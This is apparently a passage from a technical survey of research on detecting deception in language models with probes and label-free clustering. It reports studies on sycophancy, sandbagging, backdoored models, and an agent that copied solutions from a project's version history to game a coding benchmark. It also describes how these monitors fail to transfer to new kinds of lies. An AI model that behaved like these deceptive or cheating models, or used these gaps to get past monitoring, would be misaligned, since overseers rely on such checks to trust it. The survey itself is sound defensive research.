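Suppose two probes both give a weight of 1 to a feature whose standard deviation is 1. Each also gives a weight of 10 to a feature that the other ignores and that hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The ordinary cosine between the probes is 1/101, or about 0.01, which makes them look unrelated. The Mahalanobis cosine is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, because the probes rank responses almost identically.

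In the earlier example with a template cue and a deception cue, the trained probe had weights (10, 2). On test data where only the deception cue differs between classes, the best probe has weights (0, 1). The noise gives each feature a variance of 1. The deception cue also averages 2 units higher for deceptive responses, which adds 1 to its variance when the classes are equally common. Σ therefore has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the Mahalanobis cosine is

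(2 × 2 × 1) / (√(10² × 1 + 2² × 2) × √(1² × 2)) = 4 / (√108 × √2) ≈ 0.27.

This low value fits the probe's AUROC of 0.61 on the same data. The calculation needs the full covariance, including the difference between the classes. Using the noise covariance alone would give 0.20, the same as the ordinary cosine.

For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared the probe trained on one with the probe trained on the other, using a Mahalanobis cosine computed with the second dataset's covariance. This measure predicted the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset with an R² of 0.98 (R² is the share of variance that a straight line explains), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, including pairs with excellent transfer, so an ordinary cosine near zero is poor evidence that two kinds of lie are unrelated.

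Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved why the fit is so close. Let d be the number of standard deviations by which a probe separates the two classes in the test data. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), as before. If the classes are also equally common and the test dataset's own probe separates them very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to

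d / √(4 + d²).

Both formulas give S-shaped curves, and plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. The relationship weakens if these conditions fail. It also weakens, to an R² of 0.79, if the reference probe is just the difference between class averages.

The second formula is also the correlation between the probe's score and the true label. When the test dataset's own probe is nearly perfect, agreeing with it is almost the same as agreeing with the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore close to another measure of how well the probe performs on the new data, and it explains little about why. It also doesn't reduce the labeling needed, because training the reference probe requires labels for the new data, and those labels could be used to measure the AUROC directly.

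### Erasing one kind of truth

Better evidence for a mixture of general and specific directions comes from deleting directions and seeing what remains. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions all had high accuracy across the datasets. After deleting these and other directions that several datasets shared, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. They found directions that were still accurate on their own dataset but near chance on the rest.

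The researchers also used LEACE, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a chosen label, to erase one type of truth at a time. New probes could no longer detect the erased type, but they were as accurate as before on the type they were trained on. Among the remaining types, they now transferred to some but not others. When the researchers fitted a simple model of shared directions to these results, it assigned the most weight to directions shared by three to six of the datasets, and little to directions shared by all the datasets or unique to one.

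These results make a single truth direction unlikely and rule out complete separation between the types of truth. They are less informative about the most specific directions, because each type comes from one dataset. A direction that works only on that dataset could reflect how its false statements were written.

### Training can push the kinds apart

Post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into a chat assistant, can change how much two kinds of lie have in common. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual, definitional, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain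 why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, though they didn't test whether it causes the behavior.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that sycophancy and lying have more in common than this. Pandey studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in twelve models. For each model, Pandey listed the heads that responded most to whether a user's claim was wrong and the heads that responded most to whether a plain statement was false. The two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised how often it agreed with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed about the same. Probes trained on the sycophancy prompts and tested on plain statements had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

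Pandey's labels record whether the user was wrong, regardless of the model's reply, and the probes read activations from before that reply. The probes therefore transfer from one sort of false claim to another, much as the probes for the five types of truth do. In Ying and colleagues' data, the model always agrees with the user. Both results could be right if models usually have an internal signal that a claim is false but agree with the claim mainly when that signal is weak.

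Shared heads also don't guarantee a shared direction, which a linear probe needs. When Pandey's models agreed with users on matters of opinion, they used many of the same heads, but the direction for opinions was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors.

### Finding the part that transfers

If general and specific directions are mixed together, discarding the specific ones might improve transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B. The training data were lies and honest answers in role-play. One test was whether a simulated trader lied in a report about using inside information, and another was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation.

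Yoo and Skapars described each activation by its principal components, which are directions computed from the training data and ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and searched for a useful subset by adding one component at a time, always the one that most improved AUROC on labeled examples of the target task. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target. They measured the results on target examples that the search had not used.

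| Training data and components | Insider-trading report, AUROC | Sandbagging, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target task, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe trained on role-play performed almost as well as one trained on the target task when it used the right components. But choosing those components required labels from the target task, and the sandbagging dataset had 621 labeled examples. An operator with that many labels could train a probe directly on the target task and get slightly better results.

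The chosen components also differ greatly between tasks. On a third test, the trader had to confirm that it had not used inside information. Across the three pairs of tasks, the chosen sets share five components in total, and no component appears in all three sets. Random sets of the same sizes would share about four. The results therefore show that a small set of components works for each target, but they give little evidence that different kinds of deception share a set. A shared set could still exist, because a step-by-step search may choose almost arbitrarily between equally useful components.

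Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without target labels. They gave GPT-5 mini the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. On insider-trading reports, a probe limited to the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the full-activation probe and the probe whose components were chosen with target labels, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. One top-rated component contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. This contrast may well help to detect lies, but honest people also deny things, so it could cause false alarms, as denials of knowledge did for other probes.

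### Kinds that the training data left out

A single direction can work for every known kind of deception even if training on any one kind isn't enough to find it. Ying and colleagues' joint probe demonstrates this for their datasets, but it was trained on examples from every dataset in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would perform on a new kind. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector. They also cite more encouraging earlier work, in which a probe trained on over 40 datasets detected false statements in new tasks.

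Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether training probes on several kinds of deception helps them detect lies from other datasets in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, then tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench. The mixture was never the best training data at either of the two layers they tried, and the best single kind depended on the dataset and the layer. They sampled only 1,000 training examples from their collection, so the mixture may have contained too few of each kind, and they didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

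The probes' scores were also inverted on HP-KR, the dataset in which models deny hazardous knowledge. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, most of the transferred probes had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, while a probe trained on part of the dataset scored about 0.95 on the rest. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these lies and plain fabrications in opposite ways, but the wording of the denials could again have caused the inversion instead.

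Cooney and colleagues trained the instruction-pair probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied prompts instead of its original pair. Across 31 models, median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original pair. Some models improved, but accuracy for Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 0.95 to 0.82. Varying the instructions is therefore not enough by itself to reliably improve the probe, perhaps because every example still contains an instruction to deceive.

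A training set can also be less varied than its number of sources suggests. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training transcripts from 28 families of scenarios, and believe theirs is the largest and most diverse dataset of falsehoods. But 19 of the families, containing 76% of the transcripts, are existing datasets with follow-up questions added. The rest include deception games, pressure to lie, and conversations in which the assistant has already behaved disreputably. The researchers acknowledge that almost all the settings are simple or unrealistic compared with how people use the most capable models.

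The most important difference for a monitor may be between lies a model was asked to tell and lies it tells unasked, because researchers can easily produce the first kind but a monitor mostly needs to catch the second. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt stated a fact and asked a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to deceive. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Training on instructed deception gave an AUROC of at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

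A likely reason for the asymmetry is that a probe trained on instructed examples relies partly on the instruction, which spontaneous examples lack. Luikham also trained classifiers to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. When trained on instructed examples and tested on spontaneous ones, they correctly classified almost all the honest responses but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

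Luikham reports that the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions is 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 for random vectors. Random vectors are too low a baseline, because activations vary mostly along a few directions and any two averages of them tend to point in similar directions. When Pandey shuffled the labels in six other models, cosines as high as 0.30 to 0.50 could arise by chance. The transfer between probes is stronger evidence that instructed and spontaneous deception share something.

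A detector trained on both instructed and spontaneous deception can still fail on the spontaneous kind when it is rarer. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 for a detector on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for one on Llama-3.3-70B. Both detectors separated instructed deception from truthful responses almost perfectly, but they barely separated spontaneous deception from truthful responses. This failure had little effect on the overall AUROCs because spontaneous cases made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger. With those proportions, a detector that was perfect on instructed deception and at chance on spontaneous deception would have overall AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.98.

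## Can the clusters be found without labels?

A monitor trained only on known kinds of deception may miss new ones. If activations clustered by honesty, a clustering method could find the deceptive clusters without any labeled lies, including kinds of deception nobody had thought to label. Looking for clusters without labels is therefore the most direct test of the cluster assumption. So far, label-free methods have tended to find whatever varies most in the data, which is sometimes whether a statement is true but can also be wording or a character's opinion. There seems to be no published measurement of how well clusters in unlabeled activations match honest and deceptive responses.

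### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known label-free method looks for truth rather than deception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few other features of a model's activations to obey this rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that does:

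1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, but the method doesn't know which.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Without this normalization, the texts would form two obvious clusters, one for each final word.
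3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, using a loss that needs no labels.
4. To answer a question, average the probability of the "Yes" text with one minus the probability of the "No" text. Answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for the two texts, the loss for one pair is

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

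The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes that answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

A fully confident probe would have the same loss if all its answers were reversed, so CCS separates statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possible assignments and kept the better one. This requires labels, though a handful would be enough. They also describe a method that needs no labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one is true and the other is false, so the claim that both are true must be false, and the group that claim falls in is the false one.

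Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and averaged the results over five models. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A linear probe trained on the same activations with labels reached 83.7%, so without labels CCS did not recover much of the information about truth that a linear probe could read.

They also tried two simpler methods, which cluster the differences between the two normalized activations in each pair. One splits the pairs at zero along the top principal component, the direction in which the differences vary most. It scored 70.1%. The other, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the pairs form two tight groups, by minimizing

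(variance of scores below 0 + variance of scores above 0) / total variance.

This ratio is about 0.73 for a single bell curve centered on zero and 0.2 for two equal bell curves whose centers are six standard deviations apart. The method scored 70.2%. Burns and colleagues conclude that true and false examples are often well clustered in these differences.

That is encouraging for the cluster assumption, but contrast pairs make the problem much easier. The two texts in a pair share their topic and almost all their wording, so taking the difference between their activations cancels most of what would otherwise dominate them. A monitor on ordinary traffic has no such pairs. A low ratio can also occur simply because activations have many dimensions. If they have more dimensions than there are pairs, some direction gives a ratio of zero for almost any way of splitting the pairs in two.

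Burns and colleagues didn't test CCS on lies. In their closest experiment, they put absurd wrong answers before each question. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations scored 83.8%. But correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the extra text itself rather than from the model giving answers it represented internally as false.

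### Any feature can be consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the consistency rule doesn't single out truth, because a probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe gives p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both CCS losses are zero.

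Farquhar and colleagues point out that such probes exist in theory, but that training may not find them and a linear probe may not be able to express them. The second limit rarely applies when the training set is small, because a linear probe in thousands of dimensions can fit almost any split of it. The split CCS finds therefore depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

To test this, the researchers randomly added "Banana" to half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, once described as positive and once as negative. On activations from Chinchilla-70B, simple clustering methods now separated Banana from Shed but did no better than chance at separating positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes separated the two words perfectly. A plot of the activations still showed some grouping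 by review sentiment, but the grouping by word was more prominent.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why the word matters even though it is the same in both texts of a pair and should cancel. Let e be +1 for a text that says "positive" and −1 for one that says "negative". Let w be +1 for Banana and −1 for Shed. Suppose the model represents the product e × w as well as e and w. The difference between the two texts in a pair then contains w − (−w) = 2w, which is +2 for every Banana pair and −2 for every Shed pair. Subtracting the overall averages doesn't remove this term, because the two words are equally common and their contributions average to zero.

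A more realistic distraction had the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues told the model that Alice was an expert on reviews and added her opinion, chosen at random. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, since they could have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In another experiment, the prompt's examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on new texts about companies, even though the prompt didn't state her view of those texts. The simpler clustering methods mostly gave the right answer.

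Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to avoid distractions like Banana but still confuse the model's beliefs with other people's. A model that predicts internet text needs to represent what many people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the model's own. This matters for lie detection because a model playing a deceptive character also has to represent what the character claims.

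Burns suggested in 2022 that there may be few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many. A long list isn't necessarily a problem for a monitor that can use a few labels. Suppose a method lists 1,000 directions. One tracks the model's beliefs, and each of the others agrees with it on half of all questions. Each label then rules out about half of the remaining wrong directions, so after 17 labels, fewer than 0.01 wrong directions would remain on average. But a direction that tracks the beliefs of a well-informed character may agree with the model's beliefs on 99% of questions. To tell those two directions apart, an annotator needs labels from the other 1% and has to know what the model believes there.

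### Removing the more prominent features

Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalization, which finds and removes distracting features before training CCS or another label-free method. They average the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts in each pair, which should cancel the difference between true and false. They then run HDBSCAN on the averages, an algorithm that finds dense groups without a preset number of groups. Within each group, they normalize the activations of the positive and negative texts separately.

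In the Banana group, w is always +1, so e × w equals e, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The truth remains because "positive" is true of some reviews in the group and false of others.

The table gives accuracies on the reviews' true sentiment for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 0.77 | 0.77 |
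| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Top principal component with cluster normalization | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalization recovers more than half of the performance lost to the random words. It also helps CCS when the distraction is Alice's opinion, but hardly changes the result for the top principal component. Laurito and colleagues found that the distractions had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Only a few of Laurito and colleagues' CCS probes on Mistral learned Alice's opinion, and they couldn't reproduce the result about companies.

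Cluster normalization doesn't distinguish the model's knowledge from that of a character it is playing, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked Mistral to judge common claims, the top principal component was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 79% with a prompt that introduced the answers as a careful professor's, whether or not they applied the normalization.

Cluster normalization also removes the most obvious clusters as a nuisance, but a deception monitor that is easy to train would rely on them. If a model aims to mislead the user throughout a conversation, that aim is a feature of both texts in any contrast pair built from the conversation, so cluster normalization would remove it.

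### What followed

Later work suggests that CCS succeeds mainly because truth often causes a lot of variation between the texts in a pair. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points. At the answer token, average accuracy ranged from 100% on number comparisons to 54% on a test of whether one sentence implies another. They then removed each loss in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence loss. The confidence loss pulls the probe toward directions in which the activations vary most, so this variation contributes more to CCS's accuracy than the logic of negation, which the consistency loss encodes.

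Schouten and Bloem replaced the two losses in CCS with an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution. It finds directions in which the two texts of a pair differ a lot compared with what they have in common. The method performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on a random start. They also found that CCS is unreliable on datasets whose pairs don't isolate a single feature. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on CCS to measure how robust a model's latent knowledge is.

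The need for a prominent feature also limits newer methods. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) notes that label-free probes require the desired feature to be the most prominent difference between the texts, while supervised probes only require it to be present. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method in which a model generates its own training labels. The method did no better than random guessing when the target was an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no way of knowing about.

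In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are too easy. In most of them, no feature is more prominent than truth, the two classes are equally common, and every question has a clear answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested both label-free methods and methods trained on easy questions. None performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

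Deceptive responses are usually rarer than honest ones. Suppose the centers of the two classes are four units apart along some direction, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in that direction. If half the responses are deceptive, the difference between the classes adds 4 to the variance in that direction. If one in 100 is deceptive, it adds only 0.16. A method that looks for high variance would then pick out almost any common difference in topic or length before it picked out deception.

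Even a perfect truth direction wouldn't make lies form one cluster. Suppose a model's activations encode only what it believes and what it says, each as yes or no. Responses then form four clusters at the corners of a square, with the lies, where belief and speech disagree, at two opposite corners. The cluster assumption holds because each cluster contains only lies or only honest answers, so an annotator needs to label just one response from each. But no flat boundary separates the lies from the honest answers, so a linear probe can tell them apart only if the activations also encode whether belief and speech disagree.

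A monitor can calculate the mismatch instead, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) does for multiple-choice questions. Its detector scores how strongly the model seems to recognize each option as correct, then subtracts the chosen option's score from the highest score. If the scores are 0.2, 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3 and the model chooses the third option, the result is 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7, which suggests concealment. The detector doesn't need the correct answers when it is in use, but its direction comes from an earlier version of the same model answering the questions honestly, so the operator must have that version.

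### Grouping what agents do

Clustering can be useful even if nobody expects the clusters to separate good behavior from bad. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that searches for unusual behavior in AI agents and leaves people to judge whether it is bad. The tool works on text rather than activations and targets misbehavior in general, including ways of cheating on benchmarks.

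Hodoscope splits each agent's run into single actions, and a language model summarizes what each action did and why. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, which Hodoscope places on a two-dimensional map. It then compares groups, such as different models on the same benchmark, and highlights areas where one group's actions are much denser than the others'. A person reads a few actions from each highlighted area.

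On the coding benchmark Commit0, the map showed a dense group of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 searched a project's version history. The history still contained the code that agents were supposed to write, and the model was copying it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

Zhong and colleagues measure how many actions a reviewer has to read before reaching the first clear case of misbehavior. On three test sets, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 actions with Hodoscope, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. They deliberately don't report precision or recall, because the tool doesn't label anything as misbehavior. An unusual cluster may just reflect a different way of debugging.

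When Zhong and colleagues left out the summaries, the average on the third test set rose from 3 actions to 31, perhaps because raw actions group by project and vocabulary. On a benchmark of impossible tasks, cheating formed several clusters, including one for changing tests and one for adding special cases to the code, so a reviewer would need to examine each cluster.

The researchers also tried using the clusters to improve a supervised monitor. They picked six examples of cheating from the impossible tasks and added them to the instructions of language models that judge whole runs. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but that of the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.967 to 0.926. A few labeled examples from each cluster therefore don't always help, possibly because they make a capable judge more likely to miss other forms of cheating.

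Hodoscope needs a comparison group, and it works less well if all the groups misbehave equally often. Misbehavior that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

### Measuring whether clusters are pure

Several papers contain partial evidence about clusters of deceptive activations. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) plots activations from questions of increasing difficulty and marks a response as deceptive if it is inconsistent with the model's answer to a follow-up question. As the questions get harder, the inconsistent responses gather in one cluster in models that the paper rates as more deceptive, but are spread over several clusters in a Llama model with a lower rating. Inconsistency may also be a sign of confusion, so the single cluster could contain responses to questions that the model finds hard. Similar plots in *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) show that true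 and false statements stay separable under the ordinary prompt but draw closer together in the last layers when the prompt makes the model a liar.

Nyoma comes closer to measuring a gap. On Phi-3, the residual ranks of 34 lies didn't overlap with those of honest answers or of the model's sincere errors. But on the smallest Qwen model, sincere errors also had a higher residual rank than honest answers, so a high rank on that model could mean uncertainty rather than lying. Comparing two responses to the same question avoids this problem, but a monitor can't assume that exactly one of them is a lie, as the experiment had arranged.

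*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures how well hallucinations separate from correct answers. It uses the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A value near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a value near 0 means they overlap. Hallucinations unconnected to what the model knew about the subject had coefficients of 0.33 and 0.40 in two models, while those that drew on such knowledge had coefficients of about 0. If lies also draw on what the model knows, they might be as hard to separate as the hallucinations that draw on it, though nobody seems to have published the comparison.

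The cluster assumption can be tested with few labels. An experimenter would cluster unlabeled activations, label a few responses from each cluster and see how often the labels within a cluster agree. Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011) worked out how many labels this takes in *Active Property Testing*. Let ε be the share of responses whose label differs from the majority in their cluster. Their test draws a random response and a second one from the same cluster, then compares their labels. The labels always agree if every cluster contains only one label, and otherwise disagree with a probability of at least ε.

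For N clusters, the test needs on the order of N/ε unlabeled responses but only 1/ε labels, so the number of labels doesn't grow with N. Labeling responses at random would take on the order of √N/ε labels, because a disagreement can only show up between two labeled responses from the same cluster. If 10% of responses are in the minority, 29 pairs, or 58 labels, reveal at least one disagreement with 95% probability. If 1% are, reaching the same probability takes 299 pairs, or 598 labels.

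If half the responses are deceptive and the clusters are unrelated to honesty, half of all pairs will disagree. At least one of five pairs would then disagree 97% of the time, revealing the failure. A researcher with a balanced deception dataset could run this test in an afternoon.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, any clustering is at least 99.99% pure, so the test needs data in which a substantial share of the responses are deceptive. Very small clusters are also pure automatically, since a cluster of one response is always pure. If it takes 5,000 clusters to make 10,000 responses pure, naming them all would take 5,000 labels, which is too many for a monitor meant to learn from few. The experimenter should also cluster the responses by length and by the text alone, to check whether clustering by activations does better.

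Balcan and colleagues give a second test for a gap between the classes. It also needs only about 1/ε labels, but the number of unlabeled examples grows like 1/(γ^(2d) ε²) for a gap of γ in d dimensions. If all activations lie within one unit of the origin and the gap is 0.5, the factor 1/γ^(2d) is about a million in ten dimensions and about 10⁶⁰ in 100. An experimenter would have to compress the activations to a few dimensions first, which could erase the gap.

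In the most informative version, the experimenter would form and name the clusters without one kind of deception, such as concealed goals, then add responses of that kind and see how they cluster. If they join clusters already named deceptive, a monitor could catch them without new labels. If they form their own cluster, the monitor could flag them as unfamiliar, and a person would need to label at least one example. If they join the honest clusters, the monitor will miss them, however many labels it has for other kinds of deception.

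## How many labeled examples does a monitor need?

Nobody has yet shown that clustering alone can find deceptive responses, so a monitor has to learn from labels. Estimates of how many it needs vary enormously. Some researchers have trained probes on fewer than ten dishonest answers, while others report that performance is still improving at 153,000 transcripts. Counting labels separately for each kind of deception resolves much of the disagreement. A probe can learn a familiar kind from tens of examples, but those examples may not help much with other kinds, and nobody knows how many kinds there are.

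### A handful of dishonest answers

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied the case where a developer has many examples of good behavior but very few of bad behavior. In one task, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to recognize spam, using 1,750 legitimate emails and as few as one spam email. In the other, they used Llama-3.3-70B's answers to MASK, the benchmark of honesty under pressure, with 340 honest answers and as few as one dishonest answer. They kept only questions that Llama had answered correctly without that pressure.

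With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on more negatives than positives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK for the five best probe designs, compared with training on equal numbers of each. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains almost disappeared.

A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose the average honest and deceptive activations are D units apart, and every activation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of p directions. A probe whose weights are the difference between the two training averages inherits the noise in both averages. With n₊ deceptive and n₋ honest training examples, it separates new examples by about

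D² / √(D² + p(1/n₊ + 1/n₋))

standard deviations. Let D be 4 and p be 100. Five examples of each class give an AUROC of 0.93, while five deceptive examples and unlimited honest ones give 0.97. With 100 deceptive examples, the AUROC is above 0.99 either way. In this model, unlimited honest examples help exactly as much as doubling the number of examples in both classes.

In this model, a wide gap also reduces the number of labeled examples needed, even for a probe that doesn't use clustering. The number of deceptive examples needed grows roughly in proportion to p/D², which is about 6 here. If D were 2, p/D² would be 25, and five deceptive examples would give an AUROC of only 0.72, compared with 0.92 for the best possible probe.

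Honest examples are easy to collect. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, 1,750 random responses contain 0.175 deceptive ones on average, so a developer could treat unlabeled traffic as honest with almost no errors. But the benefit of adding honest examples may not carry over to new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, training with 1 to 10 positives and many negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 and lowered recall by 3 points. They tested the honesty probes only on other MASK questions.

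Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the set this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples would. Making the set 10 or 20 times larger usually made the probes worse, perhaps because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. They didn't try this on dishonest answers. They point out that spam is an easy concept for a language model, and that some of the generated emails were very similar. Developers would also have trouble checking the quality of new examples of misbehavior if only the misaligned model itself could produce them.

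In one special case, a single pair of examples was enough. Checkervarty cites a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a probe built from one pair of contrasting texts to detect backdoored models, which misbehave when a trigger appears. Researchers had deliberately trained the backdoors into those models, which may have made the backdoors easier to detect than a lie that arises without such training.

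### Samples per kind

Checkervarty's experiments measure how many samples a probe needs for each kind of conversation. They cover three concepts other than deception: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept has four to six test datasets, and each dataset is treated as one kind of conversation. The instruction datasets, for example, include needless refusals, replies that answer an earlier question again, and replies that contradict a document the user supplied.

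Four language models wrote the training conversations, half of them from each class. Checkervarty trained a linear probe on between 10 and 590 conversations, with eight random draws at each size, and fitted a curve to the resulting AUROCs:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−c))

Here n is the number of training samples, L the starting AUROC, U the AUROC that the curve approaches and c the curve's steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of samples at which the probe has made half of its eventual gain in AUROC. If L is 0.5, U is 0.9, m is 20 and c is 1, the AUROC is 0.70 at 20 samples, 0.82 at 80 and 0.86 at 180. The half-gain size therefore measures how fast a probe learns, but a monitor with an AUROC close to U needs several times as many samples.

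When the training set mixed all of a concept's kinds, the number of samples needed varied greatly by concept. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the median half-gain size was 22 samples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following. When the generators had descriptions of the test kinds, cutting the training set from 590 samples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.06 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and by 0.08 to 0.21 for instruction following.

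To find out why, Checkervarty trained probes for each kind on that kind alone, on the full mixture, and on the mixture without it. The table gives medians for generated conversations first, then for conversations from the same sources as the test data.

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
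| Share of the gain left without the matching kind | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

Learning a single kind took 7 to 11 generated samples under every concept, only about four to six of them positive. The concepts differed in how much samples of one kind helped with another. A probe for high-stakes situations learned almost as fast from the mixture as from matching samples, so nearly every sample helped with every kind. Samples of one instruction failure helped much less with the others. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in log half-gain size to this weaker transfer between kinds when the samples are generated, and 66% when they are real.

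The class-average directions of the different kinds were nearly at right angles for all three concepts, even for high-stakes situations, where transfer was excellent. This fits the earlier warning that a cosine near zero is poor evidence that two kinds have nothing in common. The high-stakes kinds behave like several clusters on the same side of one boundary. The instruction kinds are closer to the earlier example in which each kind of lie raises its own feature.

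Checkervarty also offers a rule for estimating the cost of a mixture. Let K be the number of kinds and T the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The number of samples needed for one kind is then multiplied by about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

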